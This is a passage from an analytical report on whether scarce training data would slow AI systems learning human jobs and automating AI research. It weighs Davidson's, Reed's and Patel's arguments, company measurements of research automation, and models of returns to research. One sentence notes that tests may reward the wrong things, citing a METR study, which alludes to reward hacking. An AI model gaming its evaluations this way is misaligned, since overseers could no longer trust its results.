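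Davidson expects synthetic data to help mainly by making a small amount of real data go further. A model could generate many variations from a few real examples of a job, then train on those variations. This would reduce the number of real examples needed, but if the original examples leave out an important part of the job, the variations probably will too.

### Jobs that leave no record

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed argues that AI companies have plenty of commentary and advice about most jobs but no record of the steps involved in doing the work. He compares learning a job from such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. His example is the card game Dominion, which Claude writes about convincingly even though it isn't a strong player. He considers programming an exception because the text on the web is the work itself. He guesses that without the internet,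 teaching models to program would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most jobs are in that position today.

The distinction is sound, but programming is less of an exception than he suggests. A finished program, like a finished contract, doesn't show how someone wrote it, though version histories preserve some of the steps. Programming also has automatic tests that are easy to run, which let models practise. In the office experiment by Mehta and colleagues, the model's success rate on similar unseen tasks rose from 10% to 27.5% without human demonstrations. A model can therefore turn some of what it has read into practical skill if people write a few hundred tasks and reliable graders. However, the final success rate was still low, and a program could check the results of those tasks.

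Reed next claims that even an enormous gain in sample efficiency doesn't help when there is no relevant data. The arithmetic is right, but a new employee also starts with no experience of the job and gains it by doing the work. Davidson proposes that a better learning algorithm would need so little data that companies could collect it quickly. Reed's point rules out learning such jobs in a data centre cut off from new data, but it doesn't establish how long collecting the data would take.

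He then argues that simulations can't fill the gap. Researchers can't simulate work well if they don't yet understand it, and their tests may reward the wrong things, as in the METR study. Some information also doesn't exist until people act. He takes this idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets bring together knowledge scattered among millions of people. On this view, nobody can simulate how customers will respond to a new product, because their response depends on preferences and knowledge they reveal only when they have to choose.

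That argument is convincing for new products, elections and drone designs not yet flown in a war. It is much less convincing for bookkeeping or routine contracts, where the standards are known in advance and old cases show what happened. People face the same limit. A human product manager can't know what customers will buy until the product launches. An AI system could match that manager without a perfect simulation of the market, but it would probably need its own market feedback to do much better.

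Some feedback also takes a fixed amount of time. Transformer gives the example of medicines that slow ageing, whose effects might take 60 years to establish. More computing power or more volunteers can't shorten the wait much.

### A thousand people with cameras

Davidson proposes gathering the missing data by having 1,000 people in each job record their screens and wear head cameras. In four months, this would yield about 300 years of experience per job. He adds that skills specific to one position would take longer, because an AI system would have to follow the one person who has them, as an apprentice does.

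Whether 300 years is enough depends on how efficiently the AI system learns. The next table shows this report's own calculations for a job that takes a person three years to learn.

| How much less efficient the learner is than a person | Experience needed | People recording for four months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equally efficient | 3 years | 9 |
| 100 times | 300 years | 900 |
| 1,000 times | 3,000 years | 9,000 |
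| 1 million times | 3 million years | 9 million |

Davidson's 1,000 people would therefore be enough for a learner up to about 100 times less efficient than a person. Patel puts the present gap at thousands to millions of times. A thousandfold gap would have to shrink by a factor of ten, which is similar to the gains researchers have measured in pre-training on small amounts of text. A millionfold gap would have to shrink by a factor of 10,000; otherwise, recording a thousand jobs would take nine billion people, more than the world's population. But Patel's range is for language learning as a whole, and a pre-trained network might be closer to a person when learning one more job.

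Cost is not the main obstacle if the algorithm is good enough. Recording a thousand jobs would involve a million people. If each received $1,000 a month on top of their salary (an assumed figure), the total would be $4 billion, comparable to the billions a year that AI companies already spend on outside data.

The calculation wrongly treats 300 years of short recordings as equivalent to 300 years of experience. No recording would follow a project for longer than four months. An accountant's recordings might miss the end of the financial year, and a manager's would often end before anyone knew whether a decision was good. A thousand people doing the same job would also record many near-identical days. Recording more people would capture more rare events, but events that take longer than four months would still be cut off.

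The learner would also be watching instead of practising, so the recordings would show what experts did but not what would have happened if they had acted differently. According to Transformer, such recordings are probably too unstructured for current training methods to use directly. Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera, narrating their work and answering the AI system's questions. He expects that the company would first need months of recordings, that the first attempt would fail, and that learning to use this kind of data would take more time. He thinks these delays could add several years.

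Companies already pay for smaller collections of this kind. Davidson cites OpenAI's Project Mercury, which reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples. AI companies also buy the archives of failed start-ups, which document real work without cameras but contain only what employees wrote down.

### What experts know but can't explain

The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for what people show in practice but can't fully put into words. In *Training AI will take longer than you think* (2025), an essay on his blog Wyclif's Dust, David Hugh-Jones argues that nearly every job, including mathematics, depends on such knowledge. He points out that we know little about how it carries over between settings. Learning to be a town planner in Leeds, for example, might not fully prepare someone to be one in Bristol. He therefore expects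 AI to master jobs one at a time, even if its general reasoning becomes better than any person's.

Tacit knowledge is a stronger objection to learning from text than to learning from recordings. Nobody can write down the rules for recognising a face, but networks do it well because the pictures contain the information they need. Recordings could teach tacit skills in the same way if they captured what the expert was responding to. A screen recording may do that for spreadsheet work, but a head camera doesn't record how a piece of metal feels to a machinist, or the years of experience a negotiator uses to judge when the other side is bluffing.

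Some jobs also have too few experts. There may not be a thousand people who can write malicious instructions as well as McIntyre's company needs. Reaching the million-times row of the table would require nine million people in one job, and few occupations have that many. For rare skills, only a more efficient learner or longer recording would help.

### Would companies share their data?

Many of the people worth recording work for companies that don't want to share what they know. Davidson thinks companies refuse by default today, and notes that the most successful way to sell AI to businesses is to promise never to train on their data. A company's private data may be its main advantage over competitors, who could end up using a model trained on it.

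His first answer is that an AI company could pay a business more for its data than the business expects to earn in future, perhaps in the AI company's own shares, because the resulting model would be valuable across the whole economy. Doing this for every firm in an industry would amount to buying the industry for more than its owners think it is worth. But where many firms have similar data, the AI company would need to buy from only some of them, and each would risk losing the sale to a competitor if it held out for more. A firm with unique knowledge, such as TSMC, could demand far more or refuse to sell.

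Davidson finds his second answer more convincing. The AI company could train a separate model for each firm and promise not to let anyone else use it, so the firm would keep its advantage. He concedes that learning would be slower than with pooled data, and the difference could be large. If the thousand people in his example worked for 20 firms with separate agreements, each firm's model would have recordings of 50 people, or about 17 years of experience. By the same arithmetic, that would be enough only for a learner up to about six times less efficient than a person, instead of 100 times.

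Exclusive agreements could also fail for other reasons. Firms might not trust the AI company to keep its promise, employees might refuse to help train their replacements, and the law might restrict the use of customers' data. Davidson thinks competition would wear down much of this resistance, since a firm without AI would struggle once a competitor had it. Reed thinks owners of such data have more power than they realise. He suggests that AI companies may avoid negotiating with them by entering industries themselves, one after another, and collecting data from their own operations. However, building a working business also takes time.

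Davidson guesses that, in competitive industries, AI would learn to automate most work within a year of a software intelligence explosion. A round of recording takes four months, so there would be time for at most three rounds, even if every firm agreed to it on the first day.

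## Would an AI that does AI research run short of data itself?

Davidson's timetable for automating most jobs begins after a software intelligence explosion. That explosion can't start until AI systems are good at AI research, and those systems are trained networks. Even if testing a new learning algorithm takes little data, the network that proposes it must already be able to write training code, plan experiments and recognise a result worth following up.

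### The data for each research skill

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a scheme from Epoch AI to sort AI research into six kinds of work: deciding what to work on, designing experiments and systems, building code and data sets, running experiments, analysing results, and communicating them. Some of these produce far more usable data than others.

| Skill | Existing data | How to check an attempt |
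| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing and repairing code | Billions of lines of code, often with a history of changes | Run the tests |
| Repeating a published experiment | Papers that come with code and data | Compare the numbers |
| Running large clusters of chips | Company logs and the experience of a few engineers | See whether the training run survives |
| Choosing the next experiment | Scattered notes and chat messages | Run the alternatives too |
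| Choosing a research direction | A few decisions per researcher each year | Wait for months or years |

Published papers show little about how researchers choose what to try, because they mostly describe experiments that worked. For example, the winning programs from the NanoGPT speedrun don't show a model which ideas the contestants rejected, or why. Davidson says in his Forethought essay that if RL keeps generalising as poorly as it does now, companies may have to create data for most parts of the research process. They could record researchers' screens or build large numbers of RL environments.

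According to Transformer, Reed expects this to be slow because AI research requires many skills that take real experience to learn. These include research "taste" (a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing), coordinating dozens of projects at once and running clusters the size of small cities. Much of the knowledge is in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has run. Reed also lists making the chips, but a software intelligence explosion doesn't need new chips.

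An AI company is better placed to collect data on AI research than on any other job. It employs the experts, owns the code and the chat logs, and can watch its own systems fail at real research work. Davidson emphasizes this access. When a system does badly at a research task, the company can study the failure and write demonstrations, tests or a new environment for that task.

Practice at choosing experiments is expensive, though. In one project described below, AI agents used $18,000 of computing to investigate one research question. If a model needed 64 attempts at each question, as Mechanize assumes for ordinary RL tasks, each question would cost about $1.15 million, compared with $480 for an ordinary task. Smaller experiments cost less, but a model trained on them may learn to make choices that don't work at full scale. So data on research judgement is scarce partly because producing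 it takes so much computing.

### How much of the research can AI systems do?

Most of the evidence comes from the companies that build the systems. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small network and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing the correctness checks. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so the result does not mean that real training would run 52 times faster. But every model was given the same test, and the speed-ups rose steeply over those eleven months.

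Data for this kind of task are plentiful, and answers can be checked automatically. Systems also improved quickly at reproducing published research. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a paper's results from its code and data, the success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents a more open problem: how well can a weak model supervise the training of a stronger one? The score was how much a method closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. With a reliable score to aim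 at, the agents didn't need much research taste. Their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

Anthropic also tried to measure judgement directly:

1. It looked through real research sessions from early 2026 for moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and found 129.
2. It showed a Claude model only the work from before the detour and asked what to do next.
3. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the person had suggested the better step.

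Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Mythos Preview 64%. Anthropic had picked moments when the person did badly, so it repeated the test on 127 moments when the person's next step was already strong. The models won only about 20% of those. On these figures, Mythos Preview would win most comparisons overall only if more than about two-thirds of all decisions resembled the first set of moments. The judge also had to guess how the model's suggestion would have worked out, since the session recorded only what followed from the person's choice.

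Kirgis and colleagues ran an independent test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing, and the papers' original authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but made no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers are a small sample, but the grading is more convincing than an automatic score because the graders had spent months on the same problems and had no product to promote.

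### How much do researchers hand over?

Anthropic and OpenAI have also published measures of how their own staff use AI. In September 2026 Anthropic announced an index of how far Claude has automated its research and development. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, meaning that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work reaches at least the next level down, where Claude does large pieces under close direction. Claude does not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

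According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude examined how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. The ratings therefore come from Anthropic's own product. They measure how much of the work researchers delegate, which may rise much faster than the pace of discovery.

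OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's research staff now use 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. But more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents write is high-level planning.

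None of this shows how much faster research has become. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview multiplied their output by about four, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. By August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Both figures can be right, because a person can produce several times as much code while waiting just as long for experiments. Surveys like this are also weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticised its staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

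### Is missing data the reason that judgement lags?

AI systems do best at work with many examples and quick checks, and worst at work with few examples and slow feedback, which is the pattern a data shortage would produce. But judgement may be hard for other reasons too. It can require learning throughout a long project, which current models do poorly however much data they were trained on. Anthropic considers it possible that more data and computation cannot produce good judgement, and that it would need a new idea such as a replacement for the Transformer. It thinks it more likely that models will acquire research taste, as they have acquired other abilities they once lacked.

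Companies also accumulate research data through their everyday work. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any given time in August, and that Anthropic analysed more than a billion of their decisions from that month. Most of those decisions presumably concern work that agents can already do, so they increase the amount of data more than the range of tasks it covers. Records of researchers correcting agents are rarer and more useful, because they show an expert noticing a mistake and fixing it.

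A company doesn't have to automate every skill to speed up research, but the skills it leaves out limit the gain. Suppose choosing experiments and judging results take up 20% of research time and don't get faster. Then research as a whole can become at most five times faster, even if everything else is instant. This is Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already met this limit when people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

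Davidson dates the start of an explosion to AI-human parity, the point when a company would make about as much progress using only its AI systems as using only its human researchers. In a footnote to the Forethought essay, he argues that AI could reach parity while still learning much less efficiently than people. Without humans, the systems would do the low-data parts of research badly, needing constant checking and enormous amounts of thinking, but their speed and numbers would make up for it in other parts. In practice, people would keep doing the low-data parts, and he guesses that people and AI together would supply ten times as much thinking as people alone. If thinking accounts for half of research progress and computing for the rest, software progress would be about three times as fast (10^0.5).

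A reader of the essay doubts that acceleration can start this way. The reader argues that research taste has to keep up with a changing field, so a system that needs many examples to learn it will always be about a year behind. If so, AI might need roughly human sample efficiency before the explosion can begin, whereas Davidson expects the explosion to produce it. The first slowdown he describes is a version of the same problem.

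### New techniques that nobody has written about

Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of blog posts, tutorials, programming forum answers and working programs, with very little coming from the original paper. If an AI system invents a replacement, no such material will exist at first, and a network that learns inefficiently won't learn the new technique as well as the old one. A system that had matched human researchers could therefore fall behind them again because of its own discovery. Davidson calls this the paradigm tax and classifies it as a gap in coverage.

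Davidson argues that if the inventor of a technique writes it up and the paper is included in the next model's training data, a handful of such papers still can't replace millions of varied examples. The company training the model would have to generate a comparable amount of material showing the technique in use in many settings. Improving the learning algorithm or in-context learning would also help. Any of these would take effort and computing that today's laboratories don't need. The company could also avoid unfamiliar techniques, but then it would have fewer techniques to explore.

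How much data a model would need to understand a new technique depends on what counts as understanding it. A model could probably apply a new optimiser from a good description, using in-context learning. Knowing when the optimiser will fail, and what to try next, is closer to the judgement that models lack even for familiar techniques.

The setback from new inventions may not last. It will end if training or in-context learning improves enough for a model to master concepts absent from human writing. Davidson credits Carl Shulman with the point that AI should eventually have the advantage with new techniques. Thousands of copies of a model can practise a technique in parallel as soon as it is invented, when no person has years of experience with it.

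### Data better than the best human work

Davidson's second slowdown concerns data quality. Most past improvements in training data brought it closer to the best that people can produce. Filters removed poor web pages, companies switched from casual workers to credentialed experts, and firms such as Mechanize turned existing software into RL environments. Developers only had to extract quality that already existed in people's heads or in things they had made. Davidson calls the limit of this approach the human-quality ceiling.

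A system that is better than any human researcher can't improve much by copying one. Its developers, or the system itself, would have to construct better examples. One method is to let a model think about a problem for a long time, then train it to reach the same answer quickly. The improved model then spends a long time on harder problems, and the process repeats. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification. Each round takes computing power, whereas a human expert could have demonstrated the answer directly to a weaker system.

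Developers can already get past the ceiling of human ability in some areas. An expert can set a task that nobody can solve but whose correct answer is easy to recognise, and RL then produces solutions no person could have written. This works well for making training code run faster, but less well for choosing a research direction, where most of the difficulty is in recognising a good answer.

Davidson is unsure how much the ceiling matters. In many fields data quality has been close to it for some time, and if software progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small. Progress beyond the ceiling could even accelerate more than past trends suggest if quality gets gradually harder to improve as it nears the ceiling, because past progress would already include that growing difficulty. He leans towards the less favourable view, because extracting quality seems to him a different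 activity from constructing it.

### Would progress still accelerate?

Davidson mainly argues that both problems lengthen every step of progress by about the same proportion, so each step can still be shorter than the one before. He would be surprised if together they more than doubled the length of the explosion.

Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. The process is slower, but each improvement still takes half as long as the one before.

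The conclusion depends on the handicap staying the same. In the next table, each slowed sequence starts with the same 50% handicap, so the first step takes 18 months, and the handicap then grows by a constant factor at each step. The last column gives the total time for an endless series of steps. Real progress would reach physical limits long before that, but the total makes the rows easy to compare.

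| Handicap | First three steps (months) | All further steps included |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12, 6, 3 | 24 months |
| Constant | 18, 9, 4.5 | 36 months |
| Grows 1.2 times per step | 18, 10.8, 6.5 | 45 months |
| Grows 1.5 times per step | 18, 13.5, 10.1 | 72 months |
| Doubles with each step | 18, 18, 18 | No limit |

To end the acceleration, the handicap has to grow as fast as the steps would otherwise have shrunk, which here means doubling every time. In Davidson's own example the steps shrink from 4 months to 1, so the handicap would have to quadruple. But if each step would have been only 10% shorter than the last, a handicap growing by 11% per step is enough. His argument therefore depends on the underlying acceleration being strong.

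The handicap might well grow for a while. The first technique an AI system invents will sit among many others that people have written about at length, but after several rounds of invention, hardly anything in use will have a human literature. A handicap that doubled at every step would reach 768-fold by the tenth, but it is hard to see what would keep increasing it, because the system can't lose the human literature again once that literature is irrelevant.

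Over a few steps, the difference is still large. With a handicap that doubles each time, the first three steps take 54 months instead of 21, which matters a great deal to anyone preparing for the result. The timing of a constant handicap matters too. Suppose the first step takes 12 months, each later step would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 50% handicap arrives after the first. The second step then takes 16.2 months instead of 10.8, and no step takes less than 12 months until the fifth. For more than four years, an observer would have reason to think that progress had slowed permanently.

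### What the returns parameter measures

Models of a software intelligence explosion usually express the strength of the acceleration as a single number, r, for the returns to research. Each time the total research effort so far doubles, software becomes 2^r times as efficient. The simplest version of the feedback loop works like this:

1. Software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.
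2. Further improvements are harder to find, so the next doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one.
3. Twice as many researchers share this work, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long.

If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, each takes 1.35 times as long, so progress slows. Estimates of r are uncertain and include values both above and below 1.

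The steps of 12, 6 and 3 months fit r = 2 if each represents a fourfold improvement in software. A constant handicap lengthens every step by the same factor, so r does not change, which is Davidson's argument in mathematical form. A growing handicap lowers r. If the handicap grows 1.2 times per step, r falls to about 1.6. If it grows 1.5 times, r falls to about 1.3, and if it doubles, r falls to exactly 1.

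The simple loop assumes that research needs nothing except researchers. It also needs computing for experiments, and Herbie Bradley argues that the models should count data as a separate input as well. A common way to combine several inputs is

research = labour^a × computing^b × data^c,

where a, b and c add up to 1. During a software intelligence explosion the stock of chips is roughly fixed. If data is fixed too, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies research by only 2^a, and progress accelerates only if a × r is greater than 1. The table shows how this works for r = 2.5. Apart from the equal split between labour and computing, which Davidson uses in his own estimate, the numbers are only illustrations.

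| Inputs counted | Labour's share (a) | a × r |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labour only | 1 | 2.5 |
| Labour and computing | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Labour, computing and data | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Giving data a share of a fifth is enough to remove the acceleration in this case. Leaving data out can also inflate r itself. Researchers estimate r by comparing past growth in software efficiency with past growth in research effort, and if better data produced some of that efficiency, they credit research effort with too much. (Davidson thinks that scale-dependent algorithms could halve r by themselves.)

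How much Bradley's correction matters depends on whether data would stay fixed. Davidson says the explosion doesn't need more data, since better software gets the same capability from less, but he concedes that it needs better data. If AI researchers can improve the data by writing filters, building environments and thinking for longer, most of data's share belongs under labour and computing, and only the remainder lowers r. If the missing data can come only from people or the outside world, all of data's share lowers r. The formula may then understate the constraint, because it assumes that extra labour can substitute for data without limit.

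David Rein replies that these models also omit the gains from greater intelligence. In them, better software only adds copies of the same researcher, but it could also make each copy a better researcher. If each doubling of software efficiency also raised each researcher's productivity by about 40% (a factor of 2^0.5), labour would grow by a factor of 2^1.5 instead of 2, and the last row of the table would rise from 1.0 to 1.5.

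Rein is right that the omission biases the models against an explosion. But nobody has measured the size of this gain, and a company with a fixed stock of chips may have to choose between more copies and better ones. If making a researcher more intelligent takes better training data, a shortage of data also reduces the gain that is supposed to compensate for it, so Bradley's objection partly applies to Rein's reply too.

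### What evidence would change their minds?

In later comments to Transformer, Reed goes further than *The Goodhart Singularity* and doubts that research itself can escape the need for data. He thinks an automated researcher would probably be worst at finding new paradigms. He also argues that RL improves models one fix at a time. In his account of Mechanize's work, each environment takes one engineer a week and fixes one observed failure. He says that after more than a year of heavy spending on RL, companies should have been able to show that it generalises.

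A repeat of the study by Kirgis and colleagues could provide the evidence Reed is asking for. If agents made real progress on unpublished questions, in research areas for which nobody had built training environments, he would have to accept that research judgement can generalise without new data for each part of the job. He would change his mind about other kinds of work only if a learning algorithm chosen inside a laboratory also succeeded at jobs outside it.

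Patel expects models to need "mind-stretching amounts of human expert trajectories" for every field and skill. This is less of an obstacle for AI research than for most jobs, because AI companies already employ the experts and keep records of their work. But the field has far too few experts for recordings of their work to train a learner at the inefficient end of his range. It would count against his view if models began to learn research skills from about as many examples as a new colleague needs, or if developers bought fewer demonstrations while their models kept gaining skills.

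Evidence that software progress has slowed in fields where training data are already near the best human standard would count against Davidson's view. Testing for the paradigm tax would be easier than waiting for it to appear. A company could take a technique that its researchers had invented but never published, describe it to a model in a single paper, and compare how well the model used it with how well the model used a familiar technique of similar difficulty. The company could then train the model on thousands of generated examples and see how much of the gap closed. If the gap stayed open, or grew when a second unpublished technique built on the first, the handicap would not be constant, as Davidson's argument requires it to be.

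A useful test of Bradley's and Rein's corrections to r would vary one input to research at a time. A laboratory could give several teams of AI researchers the same chips and data, with each team having twice as many agents as the last. It could then give some teams fresh data, and others a smaller number of more capable agents. Bradley's correction would be small if fresh data made little difference to what the teams discovered, and Rein's would be small if better agents contributed no more than additional ones.
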